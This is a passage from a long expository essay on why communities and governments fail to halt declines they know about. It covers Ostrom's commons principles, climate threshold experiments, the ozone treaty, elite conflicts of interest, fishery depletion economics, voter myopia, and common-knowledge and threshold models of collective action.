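Ostrom looked for what such long-lived arrangements had in common and proposed eight design principles. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect can take part in changing them. The monitors are users or answer to the users. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence, and people can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The government does not challenge the users' right to organise. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small organisations operate inside bigger ones.

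Monitoring is the hardest of these to explain because it looks like another commons dilemma, in which anyone who watches their neighbours bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom answers that good rules make watching easy and sometimes profitable. When farmers take turns to draw water from a canal, the next in line is waiting there and will notice if the first runs over time. Guards in the Spanish irrigation systems keep part of the fines, and those in the Japanese villages keep the sake they collect from offenders. Anyone who watches also learns whether the others are obeying the rules, which they need to know before deciding whether to keep obeying themselves.

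The fines were low, rarely more than a small fraction of what a person could gain by breaking the rules. They could not have removed the temptation by themselves, as the fine in the ten-boat example would. Ostrom thinks people obeyed on condition that most others did, and that small penalties and frequent checks assured them that most others were obeying. If so, these communities had turned a commons dilemma into something closer to a coordination game. Their cooperation also broke down less easily than many models predict. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village knew that nearly everyone else was sneaking out at night to cut wood illegally. The commons survived because people stole only what they desperately needed, and witnesses kept quiet because they believed the problem was temporary.

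Ostrom chose these cases for what they could teach and says they are not a random sample. She also describes failures, including two Turkish fisheries and some Californian groundwater basins. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles more broadly, examining 91 studies and coding 77 separate cases. It counted a case as supporting a principle if the principle was present and the community succeeded, or if the principle was absent and the community failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supportive cases as unsupportive ones. Most of the criticism came from theoretical papers, while the empirical studies were generally favourable.

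That is good evidence that the principles and success go together, but weaker evidence that the principles cause success, since a community that already gets on well may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after its forest. Cox and colleagues also relied on the original researchers' reports, and many of those researchers had Ostrom's principles in mind when they judged a case.

It is unclear how far these findings extend to larger problems. Ostrom chose to study small commons, each within one country, with between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on it for their income. She left out non-renewable resources and cases in which the users could do major harm to outsiders. The atmosphere meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody can be kept out of it, some countries suffer far more than others from its pollution, and no world court can bind an unwilling minority, as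 a state court did in West Basin. Ostrom's eighth principle suggests building larger systems out of smaller ones, but Cox and colleagues found weaker statistical support for it than for any of the others.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Some declines have a threshold beyond which the damage suddenly becomes much worse. This can make cooperation easier, because a party that pulls out may bring disaster on itself. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe if the world warmed by more than 2°C. If the United States or China were confident that enough other countries would cut their emissions, it would have a self-interested reason to cut too, since its own cuts would keep warming below the threshold.

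Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this kind of situation in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, each player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and the group needed €120 by the end, or €20 per person. If the group fell short, the players risked losing everything they had kept. When the risk was 90 percent, five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50 percent, one in ten did, and at 10 percent, none did.

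The last result is not really a failure to cooperate, because gambling was better for everyone when the risk was 10 percent. A player who gave nothing would keep €36 on average, compared with €20 for a player who gave a fair share in a group that succeeded. At 90 percent, a player who gave nothing would keep only €4 on average if the group failed. Half the groups still missed the target, although all the players knew what they had to do.

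In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that players' uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference to cooperation, but uncertainty about the location of the threshold destroyed it. Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how uncertain the threshold was.

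*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the follow-up, in which each group had ten players. Each player could give up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Each chip they gave paid every player €0.05. If the group gave fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

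If the players know that the threshold is 150, they face a coordination game. They can reach the threshold by each giving ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, at a cost of €6 per player. Anyone who then held back one expensive chip would save €0.95 and lose €15, so nobody has a reason to do it.

If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip has only about a 1 in 100 chance of being the one that prevents the loss. For the player who gives it, that chance is worth €0.15. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays, the player gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The ten players together get back €2, so the group would gain from the chip, but the player who gives it loses. That is the ten-boat problem again. More generally, if the threshold lies somewhere in a range that is *w* chips wide, then for a chip given within the range

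private return = 15/*w* + 0.05

This is more than €1 only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. The results changed sharply close to that line:

| Threshold | Private return on a €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15.05 (for the last chip needed) | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

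Each version had only ten groups, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop from 80 percent to zero is too large to put down to chance. A sound incentive also isn't always enough. When the range was 145 to 155, each player could gain by giving the chips if the others gave theirs, but six of the ten groups still failed.

Hurlstone and colleagues thought this design unrealistic because countries deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others have done, and because scientists may learn more about a threshold as it approaches. They therefore ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six, each starting with $40. Some groups knew from the beginning that they needed $120. The others knew only that the threshold was somewhere between $0 and $240. If a group fell short, its players lost 90 percent of what they had left. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups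 unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range, either to $84 to $156 or to $108 to $132.

To compare the groups fairly, Hurlstone and colleagues counted how many raised at least $120, the average threshold. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90 percent did, compared with 30 percent of those that stayed uncertain, 40 percent of those that received the vague warning, and 70 percent of those that received the precise warning. With ten groups of each kind, the improvement from the precise warning could have been due to chance, but that warning did clearly increase contributions in the second half of the game. Only 20 percent of the groups that received it raised the $132, or $22 a person, that would have made them completely safe.

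All the players in these experiments knew that a disaster lay ahead and how bad it would be, but not exactly where it was. That uncertainty alone turned a problem that most groups could solve into one that few or none could. A society can therefore see a decline clearly enough to be alarmed but still know too little about it to cooperate. Such a case is hard to classify as a failure to perceive or a failure to coordinate. It partly meets the information test, because better information would have helped, but everyone already knew of the danger.

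Information that precise may be very difficult to get. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an estimate that the threshold for the polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a margin of about 22 percent either side of the middle. The warning that helped in the laboratory had a margin of 10 percent. Ecological warning signs also often come too late. Still, an uncertain threshold seems better than none, because Hurlstone and colleagues report that people contribute more when they know a threshold exists somewhere than when they face only gradual damage.

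When people know the threshold, communication can help a group recover from a bad start. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which a computer made three "poor" players give the maximum for the first three rounds and three "rich" players give nothing. Without communication, the rich players went on giving much less than the poor players. When players could announce what they intended to give, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and many more groups avoided the loss.

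### How governments protected the ozone layer

The ozone layer is the clearest case in which countries saw a global decline and stopped it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The treaty at first required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries. Countries have now eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. In a UN-backed assessment in 2022, scientists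 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

This resembled a commons dilemma, since each country enjoyed its own refrigerators while its CFCs damaged everyone's ozone. But Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion by cutting its own CFCs even if no other country did, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on the value the agency put on lives saved far in the future, but the cuts were worth making even if the estimated benefit was ten times too high. As one of the largest users, the United States, like the company with six boats, had a reason to act whatever the others did.

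Substitutes lowered the cost of giving up CFCs. Makers of spray cans could switch to other propellants, and some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards without CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. It had said that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it had less reason to defend CFCs if it expected to sell their replacements.

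A country with few cases of skin cancer and plans to build millions of refrigerators still had little reason to join. It could have stayed out, enjoyed the protection and perhaps attracted the factories that other countries were closing. The treaty therefore required members to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop buying products that contained them. As more countries joined, the market outside shrank. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that this made membership self-reinforcing, because once enough countries were in, the rest did better by joining. Much like West Basin's 80 percent rule, the treaty also took effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first to sign did not risk acting alone.

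Trade restrictions did not persuade every country to join. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and both did so soon afterwards. Every country in the UN eventually ratified the treaty.

The agreement still needs independent monitoring, because countries' own reports may not reveal cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen again by 2019, after the discovery became public and the Chinese authorities tightened enforcement.

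Climate change is a much harder problem with the same structure. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so replacing them costs far more than replacing CFCs did, and a country that cuts its own emissions gets only a small part of the benefit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them, and members do not restrict trade with non-members. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, 2.3 percent more than the year before. Warming this century would reach 2.3–2.5°C if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under their current policies, although they had agreed to stay well below 2°C. Hurlstone and colleagues point out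 that players facing an uncertain threshold behave in much the same way, pledging less than they propose and then giving less than they pledge. Some incentives are changing, however. Solar power is now often cheaper than new fossil-fuel plants, and since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and several other goods.

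## When those who decide do not bear the cost

The owners in the ten-boat example would all sign an enforceable agreement, but some of the people who keep a known decline going would refuse because they profit from it or expect to be gone before the damage arrives. These are conflicts of interest under the agreement test. Enforcement alone cannot settle them, because the people with the power to create enforcement don't want it.

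Diamond distinguishes two such cases from the tragedy of the commons. In one, international logging companies lease tropical forest in one country, clear it and move on to another. Once a company has paid for its lease, clear-cutting is in its best interest, and the losses fall on the next generation, which cannot vote or complain. Unlike the users of a commons, the company does not fear that a rival will take the trees, because its lease is exclusive.

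Diamond's other case is an elite that can insulate itself from the harm it does. His American examples are rich people who live in gated compounds and drink bottled water, and the executives of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Bottled water is the better example, because a city councillor who never drinks from the tap loses little by putting off pipe repairs, even if the council receives many reports on the pipes. Enron fits badly because its executives hid the losses, so the decline was not widely known. They were also less safe than Diamond supposed in 2003, since a jury convicted two of them in 2006.

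Diamond describes the Netherlands, where much of the land lies below sea level behind dikes, as a contrasting case. When he asked Dutch colleagues why so many Dutch people belonged to environmental organisations, they said that rich and poor live on the same low ground and would drown together. After floods killed nearly 2,000 people in 1953, the country spent billions of dollars on barriers. The colleagues' explanation is plausible, but it comes from an informal conversation about one country, and a deadly overnight flood is a much clearer warning than a slow decline.

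Privilege does not always lead to neglect, either. In the same essay, on the website Edge, Diamond lists societies that recognised the danger of deforestation and managed their forests successfully. They include the Inca Empire, 18th-century Japan and the paramount chiefdom of Tonga, all of which had powerful hereditary rulers. A ruler who controls the whole forest and expects to leave it to an heir may bear more of the damage than a company with a short lease.

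### The HANDY model

Wealth can also delay an elite's losses without preventing them. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted the standard equations for wolves and rabbits, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. They split the people into two classes and added a store of wealth that people can live on when production falls. The model therefore has four variables, Commoners (*C*), Elites (*E*), Nature (*N*) and Wealth (*W*), which change each year as follows:

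change in *C* = births − deaths among Commoners

change in *E* = births − deaths among Elites

change in *N* = γ*N*(λ − *N*) − δ*CN*

change in *W* = δ*CN* − Commoners' pay − Elites' pay

Nature regrows at a rate that depends on γ and is fastest when Nature is at half of λ, its maximum size. Only Commoners work. Each Commoner turns a fraction δ of Nature into Wealth every year and draws a subsistence wage, while each member of the Elite draws κ times as much. If Wealth falls below ten years' pay for everyone, all pay shrinks in proportion, and the death rate rises among people whose pay drops below subsistence.

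In the main runs both classes have a birth rate of 3 percent a year. Their death rate is 1 percent in good times and 7 percent in total famine. If κ is 100, the Elites still have enough to eat when Wealth has fallen to a hundredth of the threshold:

| Wealth as a share of the threshold | Commoners' death rate | Elites' death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 1% |
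| 1% | 6.9% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 7.0% | 4% |

At half the threshold, more Commoners die than are born, while the Elites have given up only luxuries and their population still grows by 2 percent a year.

Motesharrei and colleagues first ran the model without Elites. At the depletion rate that supports the most people, the population levels off smoothly. At 2.5 times that rate it overshoots and settles at a lower level, at 4 times it booms and collapses endlessly, and at 5.5 times everything falls to zero permanently. Overuse alone can therefore ruin a society even when nobody is shielded from its effects.

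They then repeated the smooth run with one member of the Elite for every 100,000 Commoners. For about 500 years the two runs look almost the same. But the Elites double every 35 years, so by then there are about 20,000 times as many of them as at the start, and they consume the store of Wealth. The Commoners starve first, and the Elites follow because nobody is left to work. Nature recovers. More than 400 years pass between the peak of Wealth and the collapse. In another run, with κ still at 100 and depletion at 15 times the sustainable rate, the collapse takes about 250 years from when Wealth begins to fall, and Nature does not recover.

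Motesharrei and colleagues call the Elites' wealth a buffer that allows "business as usual" to continue, and suggest that it may explain why Roman and Mayan elites seem to have been oblivious to what was coming. But the buffer could also let an elite knowingly wait out the famine, which would be a conflict of interest rather than a failure to perceive the decline. The equations do not distinguish these cases because neither class makes any decisions, and both δ and κ stay fixed while the Commoners starve.

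Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge that holding inequality fixed is a limitation. They also assume that the effects of technology on resource use cancel out, and they combine forests, minerals and sunlight into one quantity. A more serious weakness is that the Elites are a caste that grows only by having children and never loses members to the class below. If the two classes have the same birth rate, the equations have no steady state with any inequality. Even Elites who earned just 10 percent more than Commoners would eventually outgrow them.

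To get a stable unequal society, Motesharrei and colleagues lowered κ to 10 and gave the Commoners a birth rate of 6.5 percent and the Elites one of 2 percent. They call the result an optimal equilibrium, meaning the largest population that such a society can sustain. Under their equations, Commoners live on a twelfth of a subsistence wage and 6.5 percent of them die each year. There are also 65 Elites for every 100 Commoners, which is too many to resemble an elite. These numbers are a poor basis for advice on inequality.

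The fit with history is loose too. Motesharrei and colleagues say that they did not intend the model to describe individual cases, yet they offer Easter Island as an example of exhausted Nature and the Maya as one of collapse through lack of labour. The genetic evidence against a population crash on Easter Island in the 1600s counts against the first example. For the Maya, the model leaves out drought, although the climate of the Yucatán was drying. *Sustainability or societal collapse, dynamics and bifurcations of the handy model* confirms mathematically that some of the model's collapses are irreversible, but this is a check on the equations, not evidence about Rome. The model does show that an elite with large reserves can live well long after others begin to starve.

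### When it pays to use up a resource

An owner with no rivals and perfect information may still choose to destroy a resource. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark criticised economists for focusing on competition between fishers. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes his warning that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" because extermination was more profitable.

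Suppose a company owns a fish stock that would bring in $1 million if the company caught and sold all of it today. The stock grows by 3 percent a year, so the company can earn $30,000 a year forever by catching only the growth. If it catches everything and invests the money at 7 percent, it earns $70,000 a year forever. The company makes more money by wiping out the stock because the fish stock grows more slowly than the invested money would.

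A faster-growing stock would survive, though perhaps at a low level. Fish populations usually grow fastest, in percentage terms, when they are small and have plenty of food. If the growth rate starts at *r* for a very small stock and falls steadily to zero when the stock is full, and if each fish costs the same to catch at any stock size, the most profitable stock to keep is

stock kept = ½ × (1 − *i*/*r*)

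as a share of the full stock, where *i* is the return on other investments. With *r* at 10 percent and *i* at 7 percent, the company would keep 15 percent of the full stock. The largest sustainable catch would require 50 percent. When *i* is greater than *r*, the formula gives a negative number, and the company keeps nothing.

However, the last fish are usually expensive to catch. Suppose fish sell for $10 a kilogram and cost $2 a kilogram to catch when the stock is full, and that this cost doubles whenever the stock halves. At 20 percent of the full stock, a kilogram costs $10 to catch and the company makes no profit. It would stop earlier, at about 28 percent, even with growth of 3 percent and a return of 7 percent elsewhere, because leaving more fish in the water makes every later catch cheaper. The company still depletes most of the stock, but does not destroy it.

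Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, showed that this result holds for any species whose harvest costs rise without limit as it becomes rare. Sinn gave two exceptions. Fish that swim in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may be cheap to catch down to the last school. And if a species cannot recover once it falls below a certain number, fishing may still be profitable when the population reaches that number. For a species of the second kind, Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that a sole owner would do best to harvest the stock to extinction at any discount rate, if the stock started out small enough.

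Economists still disagree about how often these conditions occur. In 2007 Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn examined four fisheries, for two kinds of tuna, a prawn and the orange roughy. According to the University of Washington, they found that profits would turn negative long before the fish ran out, and that the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch. With that larger stock, boats needed 20 to 30 percent less effort for about the same catch. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, answered that fears of extinction under private ownership were "not baseless". Grafton and his co-authors replied, in a comment with the same title, that nobody could presume extinction even for a slow-growing stock and a high discount rate. Clark's result is therefore best read as a list of conditions to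 check. A single owner removes the race between boats, but whether the fish survive depends on how fast they grow, what they cost to catch and what else the owner can do with the money.

Some people may lose from rebuilding a fish stock even where a larger stock would be more profitable overall. Quaas and Stoeven (2013) found that fish processors, workers and owners of capital may all prefer inefficiently high catches, and may have enough political influence to get them. In their case study of north-east Arctic cod, these groups could lose substantially from privatisation. If they can block a lower quota, the fishery fails the agreement test even though the total gains exceed the losses.

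Some people with short horizons are too poor to wait. Diamond describes fishermen on tropical reefs who use dynamite and cyanide because their children need food today, although they know they are destroying their own livelihood. They gain almost nothing from the decline, but they might still refuse a ban on dynamite, even one strictly enforced on everyone else, unless it also provided them with food.

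### Voters and disasters

Politicians face elections every few years, so they have a reason to neglect problems that will become serious only later. Diamond reports that after the 2000 elections, a friend with connections in Washington found that the administration had a "90-day focus" and talked only about problems that might become disasters within three months. This account is second-hand, but there is better evidence on how voters treat politicians who prepare for disasters.

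Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for almost all 3,141 US counties. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual politics or exposure to hurricanes would not distort the results, and allowed for national swings. Relief spending after a disaster won votes for the president's party. A rise from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

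Preparedness was nevertheless a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending, or about $6.7 million, cut damage by about 0.105 percent over the next four-year election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or just over $7 for every dollar spent. Including later years, they put the total at about $15 per dollar. These estimates are imprecise, and the statistical margin on the $7 figure alone runs from less than $2 to about $13. They are also averages, and the next project may be less useful than the best ones already built. But even the low end of that range would justify the spending. Over the two decades to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

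Voters may simply have rewarded what they could see in their own bank accounts. In Healy and Malhotra's tests, the only relief that won votes was money paid directly to individuals, while clearing debris for a whole town won none. The tests also suggest that short-sightedness is not the explanation. If voters had short memories, spending in the year before an election should have counted for more than spending over three years, and it did not. Nor did voters reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term.

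Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In a survey of 2,932 American adults in 2021, 69 percent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20 percent wanted the opposite. The respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, and were told that those who had spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Spending more on prevention still increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A smaller survey in 2023 found that people still strongly prioritised prevention, though enthusiasm for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale.

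Praising a hypothetical governor requires no sacrifice, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures solely about disaster prevention to voters at general elections, and 82 percent passed, compared with about 75 percent of all such referendums. Some of these votes came soon after a disaster, when support may have been unusually high. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees and flood defences as one of the top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named them as the top concern. The wording of the question had changed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

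The two papers measured different things and could both be right. Survey respondents knew exactly what each governor had done, whereas few real voters hear about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues also cite research that found state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. What looks like short-term thinking may therefore be partly a failure to perceive, because voters don't know who protected them and politicians don't know that voters would have been grateful.

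### Is a short-sighted government failing to coordinate?

A government that discounts the future could be making a sensible trade. If it caught and sold an entire fish stock for $1 million and invested the money at 7 percent a year, it would have $7.6 million after 30 years. The same value of fish, growing at 3 percent a year, would be worth only $2.4 million, even if nothing limited their growth. If the next generation inherits the money and can buy whatever the fish provided, it may have nothing to regret. But if the government spends the money on a tax cut before an election, the next generation gets neither the money nor the fish. The same discount rate could lead to either decision, so the rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the trade was sensible.

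Suppose instead that each government in turn can spend 10 on levees that will save the next government 30. If a rule made all of them spend, every government after the first would be better off by 20. But the government now in office has already inherited whatever its predecessor built, so the rule would make it spend 10 and give it nothing in return. Each government is in this position when its turn comes, so each refuses. The series of governments as a whole looks like a commons dilemma, but at any given time there is a conflict of interest between one party that can decide and others that do not yet exist or hold no power. A party that expects to return to office has more reason to agree. It would gain on average from building the levees if it had more than a one in three chance of forming the next government.

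The citizens are a third party, and most of them will live under both governments. If they would accept a loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 30, a government that refuses is failing the people it works for, however well it serves its own interests. It makes sense to call this a failure, though hardly one of coordination. If the losses come after everyone now alive has died, even this complaint no longer applies. The government and its citizens may agree completely, and the people who will regret the decision have not been born and cannot object to it.

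### One name for several causes

In these cases, as with the ten boats, another warning would not stop the decline. An umbrella term that covers both kinds of case is useful to anyone who wants to know whether publicity would be enough. It also suits the many cases with mixed causes. A fishery can have boats racing each other, processors lobbying for a high quota and a minister facing an election next year, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

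The objection is that "failure to coordinate" sounds like a misunderstanding among people who all want the same thing. It hides the possibility that some people benefit from the decline, like the four families with rainwater tanks in the invented village. The name can also suggest the wrong remedy. A conference, a monitor and a schedule of fines may rescue ten boat owners, but when one side prefers the decline, it can use the same conference to veto action and as a respectable reason for delay.

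On balance, the objection is a reason to use the umbrella term only for the first step, separating known declines from unknown ones, and then to ask who would refuse an agreement and why, because the answer affects what others can offer. An elite that would lose 5 from a ration that saves everyone else 50 might accept a payment of 10, as the ozone treaty's fund paid for poorer countries' extra costs. If it won't, the others have to remove its veto or its protection from the decline, for instance by requiring councillors to drink the tap water.

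People not yet born cannot make such an offer, but a government can borrow on their behalf so that they help pay for the levees that protect them. Healy and Malhotra describe how California did this in 2006, when voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Experts had called the Central Valley's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans that August, and the bond campaign cited it on the ballot.

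## When many people know but nobody can rely on it

Sometimes most of the people involved know about a decline, but they keep quiet, don't know that the others know, or hear someone with a stake in the matter deny it. These cases fall between a failure to perceive and a failure to coordinate.

In the second version of the ten-boat example, extra fishing by a single boat destroys the stock, and an owner should hold back only if there is more than a one in three chance that all nine others will. Suppose a biologist writes to each owner to explain how close the stock is to collapse. All ten read the letter, but none of them can tell whether the others did. Each owner thinks any other owner has an 80 percent chance of having read it, and expects anyone who hasn't to fish as usual. Each therefore puts the chance that all nine others will hold back at 0.8⁹ at most, or about 13 percent. That is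 less than one in three, so all ten fish extra and the stock collapses.

If the biologist reads the letter aloud at a meeting instead, every owner hears it and sees the others hearing it. The facts are then common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from mutual knowledge, in which each person knows a fact but may believe that nobody else does.

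An announcement can change what people do even if it contains nothing new to any of them. In one of the encyclopedia's puzzles, some diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and nobody can see their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped theirs. If there are two messy diners, each already knows that at least one face is messy because she can see the other's. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that the other would have wiped her face if she had seen only clean ones, so the other must have seen a messy face too. Each concludes that her own face is messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have learned anything from the other's failure to move.

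Few people reason through many such layers. The boat owners only need to be confident enough about each other, and a meeting can easily achieve that. A meeting would not help in the first version of the example, where each owner gains by fishing extra whatever the others do. Common knowledge can even prevent cooperation. David Hume described two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest but whose corn ripens at different times. Both can foresee that whoever gets help first will have no reason to return it, so neither helps and part of both crops rots.

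There is some evidence that hearing news together matters outside puzzles. *How Media Influence Social Norms* (Kumar) describes an experiment by Eric Arias in a small town in Oaxaca, Mexico, in 2013, with a radio-style soap opera about violence against women. Some residents received it on a CD, while others heard it in ways that let them know their neighbours were listening. Knowing that others were listening reduced acceptance of the violence, and Arias found little sign that the programme persuaded people individually. During the Ebola epidemic in Guinea, community radio stations broadcast a health campaign. *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms* (Gonzalez-Torres, 2022) estimates that 13 percent of cases would have been avoided if places that could hear only a neighbouring community's station had had their own. People may also have trusted local stations more or found them more relevant,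 so common knowledge is only one possible explanation.

### One hundred people in a square

Very small differences between people can decide whether a group acts. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. (This is different from the threshold at which a resource collapses.) He used a possible riot as his example, but also meant the model to cover strikes, voting and other choices that depend on what other people do.

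In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one will act unprompted, the next will act once one person has, the next once two have, and so on up to someone who waits for 99. The first person acts, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 have joined. If the second person instead waited for two others to act, the first would still act, but nobody would join, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people.

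| | First crowd | Second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
| Average threshold | 49.5 | 49.51 |
| People who act | 100 | 1 |

Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as "solid citizens" watching a "demented troublemaker". Inferring opinions from behaviour would be just as misleading in a village where one person complains about the salty well and the rest say nothing.

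The example has an unusually neat set of thresholds, but the same thing can happen with others. In general, the share of people acting at one moment determines the share acting at the next:

share acting next = share of people whose threshold is at or below the share acting now

Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just under 12.2, about six people end up acting. If it is just over 12.2, nearly everyone does. Chance also affects how many people act. Suppose 100 people gather at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly, as in the first crowd. In about half of such crowds, no more than one person will act, because nobody has a threshold of 0 or nobody has a threshold of 1.

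The people in this model respond only to what others have already done. If they could talk first, the second crowd would be easy to start, because the person with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 could agree to act together, and everyone else would follow. In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe (1996) modeled people who can tell their contacts their thresholds. He found that cliques create the common knowledge people need in order to act, and that collective action is less fragile than the older bandwagon models imply.

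It is hard to test whether real crowds work like this, because a person's threshold can only be observed when they act. David Dozier tried to do so using records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. According to Granovetter, the model predicted much better than standard methods when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in their thresholds, and worse when they explained less. But Dozier's data included some characteristics that nobody could have measured in advance.

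### Hidden opinions

Granovetter assumed that people can see how many others have acted, but noted that this assumption fails when people act in secret. For example, women who would adopt birth control if enough others did might not know that enough already have. Sociologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

People hide opinions as well as actions. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguished a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the preference they declare in public. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. They ignore how their choice affects the country, because one person's choice has almost no effect on it.

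Suppose each side's supporters receive a reward of 1 for every 10 percent of the population openly on their side, and pretending to support the government causes a strong opponent discomfort equal to a loss of 6. If 10 percent are in open opposition, supporting the government brings a reward of 9 and opposing it brings 1. The difference of 8 is greater than the discomfort of 6, so the strong opponent keeps quiet until open opposition exceeds 20 percent, when the difference falls below 6. A milder opponent, whose discomfort is only 2, waits until open opposition exceeds 40 percent. These are Granovetter's thresholds, explained here by the rewards for joining each side and each person's discomfort with pretending. A government that almost everybody dislikes can therefore look secure for years and then lose its support within weeks.

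Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. The shah's chief opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would probably survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

The surprise shows that even well-placed observers misjudged how much support the shah had. It is weaker evidence that Iranians had hidden their views all along, since many could have changed their minds during the protests. Kuran also chose revolutions that surprised people, so his cases leave out governments that looked secure because people really supported them.

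Hidden opinions could prolong a slow decline in the same way. If most villagers rent their homes from the four families with rainwater tanks, they may say at a meeting that the water tastes fine. An official whose promotion depends on a minister may also hide an opinion, and this may have happened in the disputes inside Canada's fisheries department. Another salt reading would not help the tenants much, but a secret ballot or anonymous survey might, because it would show everyone what the others think without anyone having to speak first.

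### A survey in 125 countries

The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk used a survey of this kind to compare what people say they would do about climate change with what they think others would do. *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024) reports answers collected in 2021 and 2022 from 129,902 people aged 15 or over in 125 countries, with about 1,000 people in most countries. Together, these countries have 92 percent of the world's population and produce 96 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions. Interviewers telephoned people in rich countries and visited them in poor ones.

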